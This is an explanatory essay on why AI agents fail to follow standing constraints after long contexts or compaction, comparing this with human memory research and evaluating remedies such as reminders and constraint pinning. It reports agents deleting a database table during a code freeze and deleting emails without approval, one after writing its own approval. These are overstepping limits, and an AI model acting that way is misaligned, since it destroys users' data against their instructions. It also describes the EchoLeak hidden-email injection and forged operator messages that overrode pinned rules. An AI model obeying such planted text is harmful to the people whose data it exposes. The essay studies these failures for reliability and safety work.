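The paper drew criticism on LessWrong, starting with its use of the term "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In the discussion of the post, a co-author of the paper accepted that the word had caused confusion and proposed replacing it with "cross-sample error-consistency".

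Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the measure. He argued that companies work hard to reduce a model's total error but not to change how that error divides into bias and variance, so it is worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. He also thought that a model whose errors are mostly variance would be safer, because any bad behaviour would be less consistent across runs and over time. That is plausible for a long plot that needs many steps in the same direction, but less reassuring when one erratic command can destroy a database.

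The critic also reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models are equally or more consistent, while Sohl-Dickstein points to two of three settings where more capable systems were less consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The results for longer reasoning are stronger, and the critic does not dispute them.

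*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what that paper's results mean. A long argument can perhaps make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The spread of answers would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises the most useful objection for understanding forgotten rules. It argues that Hägele and colleagues' measure of inconsistency mixes cases in which a model lost track of information, never looked for it, or understood the situation and acted wrongly. The post predicts that the first kind accounts for most of the inconsistency in long tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, and the questions Hägele and colleagues used did not include standing constraints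 that a model could forget.

### What would it mean for the agent to know?

Whether a forgotten rule counts as misalignment depends partly on how the term is defined. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. They call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. If the system did not know its outputs would cause the harm, they call it a mistake. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

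They wrote this criterion for harms on the scale of humanity, and they leave goal drift to future work. But it is natural to try the criterion on smaller failures, such as a lost sales table, and these show how much it depends on the word "knowingly".

An agent that reads a summary that omits the freeze seems to be in the same position as the one running the grid. The original message may still be on disk, but a memo can also sit in a filing cabinet without anyone in the office having seen it. The agent may still have learned in training that deleting live data can do harm. If so, and if the table holds the only copy of a customer's records, the omission would excuse the agent for ignoring the freeze but not for destroying the records.

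A rule that is present but unused is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues say they use "know" in a very broad sense, which includes cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias. In that sense, a model that can recite the freeze might count as knowing about it, which would make deleting the table misalignment. By the same reasoning, someone who forgets to pass on a message would count as knowingly withholding it, because she could have repeated it if asked.

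A narrower test would require the knowledge to play some part in the decision. The investigator can check this by rerunning the step repeatedly with and without the freeze. If the agent deletes the table equally often either way, it makes little sense to say that it knowingly broke the rule. If the rule makes deletion rarer but doesn't prevent it, the deletion rate alone doesn't show whether the agent missed the rule in some runs or noticed it every time and sometimes overrode it.

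Misreadings are also hard to classify. An agent that honestly concludes that the freeze does not cover unused tables has made a mistake. But Shah and colleagues also count it as misalignment when training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and a harmful action is good. A model rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to read every restriction narrowly, while its reasoning shows only an attempt to interpret the words. Menon and colleagues similarly suggest that drift might come from real uncertainty or from reading the goal in a way that suits the model's existing preferences.

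Other definitions don't depend on what the agent knows, but they classify a forgetful agent differently. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defines a system as aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, so a forgetful agent could count as aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. An agent that regularly forgets code freezes has such a propensity, so it would count as misaligned.

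### Reliability fault or alignment fault?

The argument for treating these failures as reliability faults is strongest when the rule is no longer in the context. When Chen put the missing rule back into GLM-5.1's summary, the model stopped breaking it. Changing the model's values would be an odd response, since it already obeyed the rule when it was present. Shah and colleagues argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing works well, and should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. A forgetful agent also has no reason to hide what it has done or look for ways around a safeguard.

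One argument for treating forgotten constraints as alignment faults is that, in real programming sessions, summaries lost limits on the work far more often than descriptions of it. If forgetting were random, they would have lost both about equally often. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task. If training produced that preference by rewarding finished work and ignoring broken rules, the cause is the same one that researchers worry about when models learn to cheat. Calling each incident a glitch would hide this pattern and make it easier to excuse the planned violations that Saebo and colleagues found.

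The two views are partly about different models. The model that deletes the table after reading a faulty summary has a reliability problem, because it lacked information. The alignment question applies mainly to the model that wrote the summary, which had the rule and left it out. Even that omission may not reflect a deep fault. A different summarising prompt made GPT-5.4-mini keep nearly all the rules in research histories, so it had been able to keep them and had left them out because it gave them too little priority.

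## How closely do these failures match human memory and attention?

Psychologists identify many memory failures by patterns that recur when they repeat an experiment. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they confuse a new telephone number with the old one. Researchers have tried several of these experiments on language models and found some of the same broad patterns, but the details often differ. Studies of how people handle interruptions and long periods of monitoring have only rough counterparts in research on models.

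### The ends of a list

In 1962 the psychologist Bennet Murdock gave students lists of words and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, three of his groups had lists of 10, 15 or 20 words, at two seconds per word. The students remembered the first few words and the last few better than those in between, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects.

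Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz (1966) found that different factors affect the two ends of the curve. Their volunteers were soldiers, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. When the words came more slowly, the soldiers recalled more of the early words but no more of the last few. In a second experiment, some soldiers recalled the list at once and others spent up to 30 seconds counting first. The 30-second delay removed the recency effect but not the primacy effect, according to Save My Exams' *Key Study*. In later experiments described in *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory*, delay again changed only the end of the curve, while list length and the meaningfulness of the items changed the start.

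The usual explanation is that people silently repeat the first words often enough to store them in long-term memory, while the last words are still in short-term memory when recall begins. This may be incomplete. Bjork and Whitten (1974) found that the advantage for the last words returned when people did a distracting task after every word, even though the task after the last word should have cleared short-term memory. *A&S model does not fit Murdock data*, a reanalysis of the 1962 results, reports that those results contradict several predictions of the best-known version of the theory.

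*The Interference Gap* (2026) reports that people scored 78.3 per cent at position 1, 52.1 per cent at position 10 and 84.7 per cent at position 20. Liu and colleagues found a similar U-shaped curve in GPT-3.5-Turbo, except that the model did better with the first passage than with the last. In long inputs, however, many models do best with the most recent text.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang argue that the U-shaped curve is an adaptation to the demands of training. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025), they trained small models from scratch on two tasks from memory research, using lists of 64 nouns. One was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last few words. Models trained on the first task learned to start from the beginning of the list, while those trained on the second favoured the end. GPT-2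 models trained on both tasks developed the curve. A larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, recalled nearly everything but began its answers from either end of the list.

The researchers also weakened one end of the curve separately by disrupting the layers that concentrate most strongly on the first token. The models then recalled whole lists less well, especially the start, but did about as well as before when asked for only the last few words. This is roughly the reverse of Glanzer and Cunitz's result.

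The experiment shows that mixed demands can produce the curve, but not that they did so in commercial models. One of the tasks rewarded models only for recalling the end of the list, which nearly guaranteed a recency effect. The primacy effect mostly reflected where a model began its answer, since models trained only on whole lists recalled almost every word.

*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) makes a related argument about models that answer questions from a set of retrieved documents. If the most misleading documents always come first in training, an early document is less likely to be correct than an equally convincing later one. A model that minimises its errors should therefore discount early documents. Four changes to the training data each moved the curve as predicted.

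But training may not be the whole cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) finds a U-shape in how strongly each position can influence the output of GPT-2 and Qwen2 before any training. It measures influence because an untrained model has no useful recall to measure. The two accounts are compatible if the architecture creates an initial bias that training then strengthens or corrects.

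The curve also depends on the task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in most models when they had to locate one relevant document among 20, but in multiple-choice questions the first position generally did best. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) provides the most relevant result for standing constraints. It tested rules at five positions in the file of instructions that a coding agent always receives. It detected no U-shape (p = 0.94) and at most a hint that earlier rules did better, although it could have missed a small effect. Its tentative explanation is that a question directs the model to the passage it needs, whereas a standing rule has no accompanying question.

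A model version of the filled delay was uninformative. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Schooler and Zafarani gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words and tested whether it could recognise them, with or without arithmetic problems in between. It recognised every word both times, as it did with 12-word lists, regardless of position. Neither test could have shown a curve when every score was perfect, and people's curves are also flatter when they only have to recognise words.

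### Old information that gets in the way

When a colleague's phone extension changes from 41 to 57, the old number can make the new one harder to remember, which is called proactive interference. Retroactive interference is the reverse, where the new number makes the old one harder to recall. Psychologists often study both by teaching people a list of word pairs, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new second words.

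Benton Underwood (1957) compared many experiments on list learning and found that learning earlier lists made people forget a new one much faster. People who had learned no other lists forgot about a quarter of the new list within a day, while those who had learned many forgot about three quarters.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer", then asked for the latest value in each of 46 categories. Each category received between 3 and 400 values. If n is the number of values per category, accuracy fell roughly as

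accuracy = a − b ln n,

where a and b depend on the model. Each doubling of n therefore cost about the same number of percentage points, so going from 3 values to 6 did about as much harm as going from 200 to 400. At low and moderate levels of interference, most errors were old values from the right category, as they would be for someone who dialled 41.

Interference impairs recall in both people and models, but people seem to limit its effect better. Wang and Sun cite earlier experiments in which human recall stopped getting much worse after a certain amount of interference, apparently because people dropped outdated pairs as they learned new ones. The models showed no such plateau.

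People also do better when an experimenter tells them to forget earlier items. A similar instruction raised the models' accuracy by less than 10 points with 100 values per category, and their errors then clustered around the instruction's position. A fake exchange, in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier values, helped much more.

It is unclear whether the models should be compared with people working from memory or with people who can see the list. Nobody could keep track of 46 changing categories in their head, and the experiments that found a plateau used far fewer items. But someone with the list on paper would look for the last entry in each category. The models had the whole list in their context and still made the kind of errors that people make from memory.

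*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models for both kinds of interference, using the same lists. When asked for the first value in each category, the models averaged 96 per cent accuracy with 50 values per category and 25 per cent with 300. When asked for the latest value, their accuracy fell from 94 per cent with 3 values to 3 per cent with 300. All 39 models were worse overall at recalling the latest value. In comparable experiments on people, new pairs usually disrupt memory of old pairs more than old pairs disrupt memory of new ones.

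The human pattern depends on timing, however. Underwood tested people after a day, when earlier lists caused much of the forgetting. Some of the detailed model results also look unreliable. Five models from three companies have the same overall score, 162.5, for recalling first values. GPT-5 shares the top score with o1, even though GPT-5 was only 38 per cent accurate with 300 values and o1 was 100 per cent accurate. The direction of the effect is less doubtful than its size, because every model showed it.

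If this finding carries over to instructions, an agent should be more likely to keep following a freeze that the user has lifted than to miss one still in force. The finding would fit the summary in Chu's study that kept Ben Mehta's approval but lost his withdrawal of it. It does less to explain why agents miss a rule in the user's first message, since models were better at recalling first values.

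Cao and colleagues tested another form of interference, the fan effect. People become slower and less accurate at recognising a fact when they know many other facts about the same person or place. In a standard theory of human memory, the strength of the link from a cue to a fact is

S − ln(fan),

where fan is the number of facts connected to the cue and S is the maximum strength. Taking exponentials gives e^S / fan, so the facts divide a fixed amount between them, much as equally good matches divide a model's attention.

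When the number of facts per object rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89 to 74 per cent. The model still recognised almost all the true facts, and its confidence in them rose slightly, although the formula alone would make them weaker. But it accepted more false combinations of familiar objects and places, 17 per cent with 1 fact per object and 53 per cent with 20. An agent might similarly accept a permission that nobody gave after reading a lot about who may delete what.

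### Picking up after an interruption

Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton (2002), in *Memory for Goals*, treat an intention as an ordinary item in memory that competes with other intentions. Its activation, m, depends on how many times the person has retrieved it, n, and on how long they have had it, T:

m = ln(n / √T).

A goal that someone retrieves four times in its first four seconds has an activation of ln 2, or about 0.69. If she then spends 32 seconds on a telephone call without thinking of the goal, its activation falls to ln(4/6), or about −0.41. She has been thinking constantly about the call, so to resume the first task she usually needs a cue, such as the open file on her screen, to raise the old goal's activation above that of newer goals.

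In *Momentary interruptions can derail the train of thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and David Hambrick had people work through a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

The nearest experiments on models put other work between an instruction and the moment to act on it. Cao and colleagues found that intervening arithmetic had no effect, but they tested only recognition. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B hard mathematics problems, which are closer to a real interruption. The model gave fewer of the required reminders after problems that took more reasoning, but the longest solutions also added a lot of text to the context. In people, Altmann and colleagues found that interruptions of less than five seconds were disruptive.

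An agent that resumes from a summary is perhaps a better comparison, because its next step depends on the cues it finds, and half-written code is a cue to the task but not to a prohibition. According to the memory-for-goals theory, people also find a goal hardest to resume when they have no cue for it. But the person's goal is still in memory at a low level of activation, and a colleague's chance remark could revive it. If the agent's harness has deleted the text of the prohibition, a cue can bring it back only by leading the agent to a saved copy.

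### Long watches

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made an occasional jump of twice the usual distance. In his results, published in 1948, they missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four afterwards. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this decline comes from tired attention and how much from boredom or a growing reluctance to respond.

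Cao and colleagues report a result that looks similar. GPT-4.1 studied a list, then judged whether each of 1,960 statements had appeared in it, all in one continuous context. Its accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the first 280 statements to 67 per cent on the last 280.

The errors were of the opposite kind, though. People on a long watch miss more of the signals. GPT-4.1 missed fewer of the true statements as the test went on, but the share of false statements it accepted rose from 13 to 65 per cent. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes by calculating

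d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true items a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. GPT-4.1's d′ fell from 2.83 to 1.92, so it really did become worse at telling true from false. But it also became much readier to say yes, whereas people on watch often become less ready to report a signal.

Cao and colleagues point out that each later statement also came with a longer context, so their test cannot separate the effect of time on task from that of context length. Repetition alone seems to do little harm to the largest models, which stayed almost perfect in Sinha and colleagues' adding task when their history contained no errors. People in Mackworth's experiment got worse over time at a task that gave them nothing to memorize and hardly anything to do. A model receives the same text, including the command's result,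 whether a command takes two hours or two seconds to finish.

### Noticing the error

People catch many of their own slips. In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt asked people to press the right key for each signal and found that they could quickly correct wrong presses without anyone pointing them out. Lapses are harder to catch because a forgotten action produces nothing to notice. Norman might have driven home and discovered his error only when he thought about dinner.

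Chattaraj and Raj report that more than 97 per cent of the models' wrong answers in the interference tests carried no signal of uncertainty. Models explicitly refused to answer only when asked for the latest value, and did so in 8.6 per cent of the cases where they failed to produce a value.

The failures were easier to see than this suggests. In about 45 per cent of errors, the model returned no value for the category, leaving a gap that a user checking the list would notice. The test also required only values, not confidence ratings, so even a model that could have detected doubtful answers might not have flagged them.

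Rabbitt's volunteers could also compare their action with an intention they still had in mind. An agent whose context still contains the rule could in principle do the same after each command. If a summary has dropped the rule, the agent has nothing to compare its action with, so it would miss the error even if it reviewed its recent work carefully.

### What is different about an agent's memory

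The harness stores text in the context window exactly. A person who can't recall a rule may have lost it or may be unable to retrieve it at that moment, but a model that misses a rule in its context can only have failed to use it. Exact storage therefore weakens the comparison with forgetting, but the failure still largely resembles human inattention, as when a worker overlooks a notice on the wall in front of him, even if he has read it before.

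Compaction is a more serious problem for the analogy because it can remove a rule all at once, without the fragments that human forgetting usually leaves. An agent that continues from a summary without the rule could treat a later reminder as new information. It is more like a nurse who starts a shift unaware of an allergy because a colleague left it out of the handover notes. The nurse has not forgotten the allergy, though the colleague may have had a lapse.

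Nothing in an agent's context fades with clock time, so a user can stop an agent on Friday and restart it on Monday with the same context. Rubin and colleagues (1999), whose data Cao and colleagues reproduce, found that people's recall drops sharply within the first minute after learning and then levels off. But time itself may not cause much of human forgetting either. Jenkins and Dallenbach (1924) found that people remembered more after some hours of sleep than after the same hours awake, perhaps because they had taken in less new material. New text could have a similar effect on a model, though through a different mechanism. The amount and content of the text added since a rule was given are therefore better measures of an agent's risk of missing it than the hours it has been running.

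Copies of one model may also fail alike. Suppose that two people each overlook a certain rule 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Both overlook it 1 per cent of the time. If two agents have the same failure rate, p, but their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, an invented figure, the chance that both copies fail is 5.5 per cent. In practice, the correlation must depend on the cause of the failure. Two copies that start from the same faulty summary share its omissions, while the run-to-run variation that Hägele and colleagues measured would make copies differ. The correlation matters to a company that relies on one agent to check another, or that runs a thousand copies with the same rule, but it doesn't affect whether a single failure resembles a human lapse.

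### The dispute over borrowed words

Researchers who borrow concepts from psychology usually make a modest claim. Cao and colleagues, for example, use human experiments to diagnose a model's behaviour, but do not infer that it has the same internal mechanism. On this view, "interference" names a relationship between what someone has learned and the errors they make. If models show the same relationship, researchers can use the same word and draw on a century of experiments to decide what to test next. Wang and Sun, for instance, took from human studies the idea of holding the target in an easy position and varying only the number of competing values. *Learning to Forget* (2026) goes further and bases its treatment for interference in language models on the way sleep consolidates human memories.

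The opposing argument is that similar curves can have different causes. Mamba is a language model that replaces attention with a running internal state, updated as it reads. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) finds both primacy and recency in it. Recency comes from the gradual decay of that state, and primacy from a particular set of internal channels, since disrupting those channels greatly reduces it. Human primacy probably depends a lot on silent repetition, which neither Mamba nor a model with attention does when it reads a list. Slower presentation helped Glanzer and Cunitz's soldiers recall the early items, but the shared curve is no reason to expect the same of a model, which has no counterpart to reading at two seconds per word.

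In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that the programs understood. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. "Forgot" can mislead too. It suggests that the agent once had the rule in mind, that the rule faded, and that the agent might remember it with a hint. If a summariser has deleted the rule's text, all three may be false. The word also sounds like an excuse, even when the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and broke it anyway.

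*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that investigators use after accidents in fields such as aviation. It sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training or faulty software around the model; contextual factors, such as an unclear request; and "cognitive errors", which are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. Ezell and colleagues define these errors as observable flaws in output or behaviour, and say that the category helps to describe them "without implying a human-like mental state".

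The framework distinguishes most of the failures that "forgot" could describe in the case of the table deleted during a code freeze. If the freeze was in the context but had no effect, the failure was one of observation. If the agent interpreted the freeze as not covering unused tables, it was one of understanding, and if the agent weighed the freeze against the deadline and went ahead, it was one of decision-making. If compaction had deleted the freeze from the context, the failure would count mainly as a system factor, because the software that prepared the model's input was at fault. None of the framework's four cognitive functions is memory, so an investigator could classify the failure without saying that the agent forgot.

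The neutral labels don't establish which error occurred. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They conclude from the public information that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from trusted requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The same uncertainty remains in the Replit case. If the deletion is the only evidence, an investigator who writes "observation error" is making the same guess as one who writes "forgot".

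A fair test of a concept borrowed from human psychology is whether it predicts new results. Interference has done fairly well, since it predicted which wrong answers models would give, although telling models to forget, a remedy borrowed from work with people, barely helped. Serial position has done less well for standing constraints, because the predicted dip in the middle did not appear in the configuration files, and vigilance predicts the wrong kind of error.

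| Human pattern | Closest result in models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People recall the start and end of a list best | A U-shaped curve in some tasks, but none detected for rules in configuration files | Partial match |
| Different conditions affect primacy and recency | Disrupting certain layers weakened recall of the start but not of the last few words | Partial match |
| Earlier similar items make the latest one harder to recall | Accuracy fell with each doubling of the number of values | Match |
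| Interference levels off, and an instruction to forget helps | No plateau, and little benefit from the instruction | Mismatch |
| In immediate tests, new pairs usually disrupt old ones more than the reverse | All 39 models showed the opposite | Mismatch |
| People recognise a fact less well when they know many related facts | Accuracy fell, but only because the model accepted more false combinations | Partial match |
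| A few seconds' interruption makes people lose their place, and cues help them resume | Long intervening work reduced success, and agents depend on cues after compaction | Partial match |
| People miss more signals during a long watch | Accuracy fell as text accumulated, but the model missed less and accepted more falsehoods | Mismatch |
| People catch many of their own slips unprompted | Models rarely signalled doubt, in tests that never asked for it | Mismatch, on weak evidence |

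## Do the remedies for human lapses work on agents?

People guard against lapses with reminders, written notes and physical barriers, and agents have a counterpart to each. In tests, putting a deleted rule back into the context works very well. Repeating a rule that is still there probably helps too, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Barriers matter most when an agent has considered the rule and breaks it anyway, because neither of these remedies does much to prevent that.

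### Reminders

Reminders help people, within limits. *Mobile phone messaging reminders for attendance at healthcare appointments* (Gurol-Urganci, de Jongh and colleagues, 2013) combined several trials and found that about 79 per cent of patients kept an appointment after a text message, compared with 68 per cent of those who got no reminder. *Prospective Memory: When Reminders Fail* (Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein, 1998) found that reminding volunteers only of the target they were waiting for did not help, and that reminders linking the target to the action worked best.

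Mittal's reminder format produced the most impressive figure for language models, but it probably also made the test easier. Compliance with formatting rules rose from 67–88 per cent to 90–100 per cent. However, the format dropped the original writing task and left only a trivia question, so the average answer shrank from 558 tokens to 248, leaving much less text in which to break a rule. Another sign that the test had become easier is that most of the scores exceeded even the 86–89 per cent the models had reached on the writing task alone.

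A smaller experiment by Mittal changed only the reminder. Each prompt contained one to five rules and up to three arithmetic problems, and half of the prompts ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. The reminder raised the share of answers that obeyed every rule by 5.8 percentage points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek. Each figure compares roughly 120 answers with the reminder to 120 without it, so all three gains could be due to chance. In individual conditions of ten prompts, the effect ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30. The reminder may have had so little effect because it didn't mention a specific rule or when to apply it.

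Gamage suggests a schedule, in which the harness repeats the prohibitions every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3. The paper's abstract states that this restores compliance, but the paper reports no trial of it. The intervals come from the point at which compliance with the ban on bullet points falls to 50 per cent. Qwen obeyed the ban in 60 per cent of trials at turn 5 and 36.7 per cent at turn 10, so a straight line between them crosses 50 per cent at turn

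5 + 5 × (60 − 50) / (60 − 36.7) ≈ 7.1.

On that schedule, the reminder arrives when Qwen is already breaking the ban about half the time. An agent with many tools would need it even earlier, because Qwen obeyed the ban in only 10 per cent of trials at turn 5 when Gamage added the cloud-computing tool descriptions. If a reminder only returned Mistral to its turn 5 level, the model would still break the ban in about a quarter of its reports.

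Restating the rule had a clearer effect in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, where it cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight emails. Both agents behaved as if approval mattered, so they seem to have taken in the reminder without following it. The script also gave the reminder only once and then kept telling the agent to continue, which may have worked against the reminder.

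In their larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues compared a rule at the top of a long history with the same rule placed just before a question. Each question had two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the rule, so a model that ignored the rule would comply about half the time. The table shows the percentage of gpt-oss-120b's answers that obeyed the rule. The last three rows are averages over six ways of shortening the history.

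| What the model received | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 46.1 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| Full history, rule in the first message | 65.1 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Shortened history | 54.4 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Shortened history, with rules from a separate list | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| Shortened history, with the rule just before the question | 98.4 | 96.0 | 94.4 |

With the rule added after compaction, the model followed it far more often than when the rule had never left the context. The same remedy therefore helps with a rule that was deleted and with one that was present but not followed. However, the added rule came later and had much less text before it, so the table doesn't show that repeating a rule at the end of a full history would work as well.

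### Plans that name the moment

A reminder needs somebody to send it, but people can apply another remedy themselves in advance. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied what he called implementation intentions, which are plans that specify when and where a person will do something, in the form "if this happens, I will do that". In a 1997 experiment by Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report within two days of Christmas Eve on how they had spent it. About three quarters of those who had specified a time and place did so, compared with about a third of the others.

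Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found a fairly large average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Effects in field trials have been weaker. When Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) asked employees to write down the date and time of a planned flu vaccination, the share who got one rose from 33 to 37 per cent. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, found that planning gym visits had no detectable effect on attendance. McDaniel and Scullin (2010) found that such plans did not protect prospective memory when the main task became very demanding.

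For an agent, the equivalent is a rule that describes the command it applies to. "Leave the live database alone" could become "Before any command that changes or deletes a table, check which database it will run on, and stop if it is the live one." This may help, because in the reminder tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o acted on almost all the rules that shared words with the user's later plan. But the tests used different scenarios rather than two wordings of one rule, so the benefit for agents is still a guess. An agent could also read the more specific rule as permission for anything it doesn't list, such as a change to the server's settings.

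### Checklists and pinned rules

The case for checklists became famous through surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other changes could have contributed.

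Larger studies have not always repeated the result. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) examined 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. In Brazil, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 118 intensive care units to usual care or to a programme of checklists, daily goals and prompts. The programme did not significantly reduce deaths in hospital.

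One explanation is that staff can fill in a checklist without doing what is on it. *Prompting Physicians to Address a Daily Checklist and Process of Care and Clinical Outcomes* (Weiss, Moazed and colleagues, 2011) compared two teams in one intensive care unit that used the same checklist. For one team, a doctor who was not treating the patients asked about any item the team had skipped, and that team's patients did better. The study was small and covered one hospital, but it fits the view that a checklist is most useful when something raises each item at the right time.

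An agent's closest equivalent to a checklist is a short list of rules that the harness keeps outside the summary. Chen calls this technique constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a protected store, adds the exact words back after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains them. The violation rate was 30 per cent after ordinary compaction and zero in all seven models with pinning. With no violations in 189 episodes, the true rate under the same conditions is probably below 2 per cent.

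The pinned rules averaged about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token history. Pinning them didn't make the agents too cautious. Chen also gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague inside the company or a purchase below the spending limit. The agents completed 99 per cent of these with pinning, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was left in the full history. They committed no violations when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 irrelevant ones.

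Agents broke the pinned rules in 17 per cent of 60 episodes when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace those rules. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered this only to 10 per cent. Because the pinned text was still there, an agent that believed the forged message had made a mistake rather than forgotten the rules.

The method also has a weakness that Chen's short tests could not reveal. After the harness restores the rule at compaction, the rule gets further away with every step. If the next compaction comes 100,000 tokens later, the agent can miss the pinned rule just as it might have missed the original. Repeating the rule more often would deal with this and use few tokens. A 47-token reminder before each of 500 steps would add 23,500 tokens to the context if the harness kept every copy, or 47 if it deleted the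 old copy each time.

### Finding the rules to pin

Pinning protects only the rules that reach the store, and Chen notes that it needs rules someone can quote. Finding those rules in ordinary conversation is a separate problem, for which Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that read each user message as it arrived. The model was also given the agent's previous reply, to help it interpret phrases like "do that from now on", and the current list of rules, to avoid adding duplicates. At compaction, the harness attached the list to the summary.

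The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the test rules, depending on the kind of history. Using it resulted in compliance of 93 to 96 per cent, as shown in the fourth row of the table. The extra reading took at most about 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

A simpler approach is to tell the summariser to keep the user's rules. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the chat histories, retention rose from 1 to 25 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent with Qwen3-30B, still far below the 90 per cent achieved with the separate list. Like the separate list, a nurse's note of an allergy, written when she hears about it, has a similar advantage over reconstructing the whole shift at handover. Repeating a rule in up to ten different messages also made a summary much more likely to keep it, but going beyond about 30 added little.

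The results for the list are probably too optimistic for everyday use. The rules in these tests began with "For the rest of this session", which practically tells the extracting model what to look for. The model was told to ignore anything that applied only to the current task and to discard doubtful cases. Summer Yue's request not to act until she said so was part of one particular job, so such a model might well have left it out. The model was also weakest on the rules that are most dangerous to lose. It caught 97 per cent of preferences, such as using metric units, but 88 per cent of limits on actions, and only 83 per cent of those limits in the chat histories.

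A persistent list of rules can also keep them for too long. Wang and colleagues describe how the model adds rules but no step for removing them. Suppose a user declares a code freeze on Friday and lifts it on Monday. The list might then contain only the freeze, or the freeze and a later entry that contradicts it. Interference tests by Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the agent may well follow the old rule. It would then refuse legitimate work or keep asking for permission it already has. It would help to record who gave each rule and when it ends, and to show the list to the user, who could cross out what no longer applies.

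### Notes in view and notes in storage

Some memory systems put their contents into every request, while others store notes that the agent has to search. Searching saves space, but it brings back the difficulty of prospective memory, because the agent must realise that it should look. A person has the same problem with a note kept in a drawer instead of taped to the front door. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily notes but never looked them up. Automatic searching only partly solves this, because a search based on the agent's next command could easily miss a rule that shares no words with it.

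Searched notes are therefore better suited to facts that a task will call for by name, such as a supplier's address. A standing constraint should always be in the agent's context, because nothing in the task may prompt the agent to search for it. But that space is limited. If users put every preference there, the important prohibitions end up among dozens of other instructions, and Mittal found that o4-mini obeyed five rules together much less often than one.

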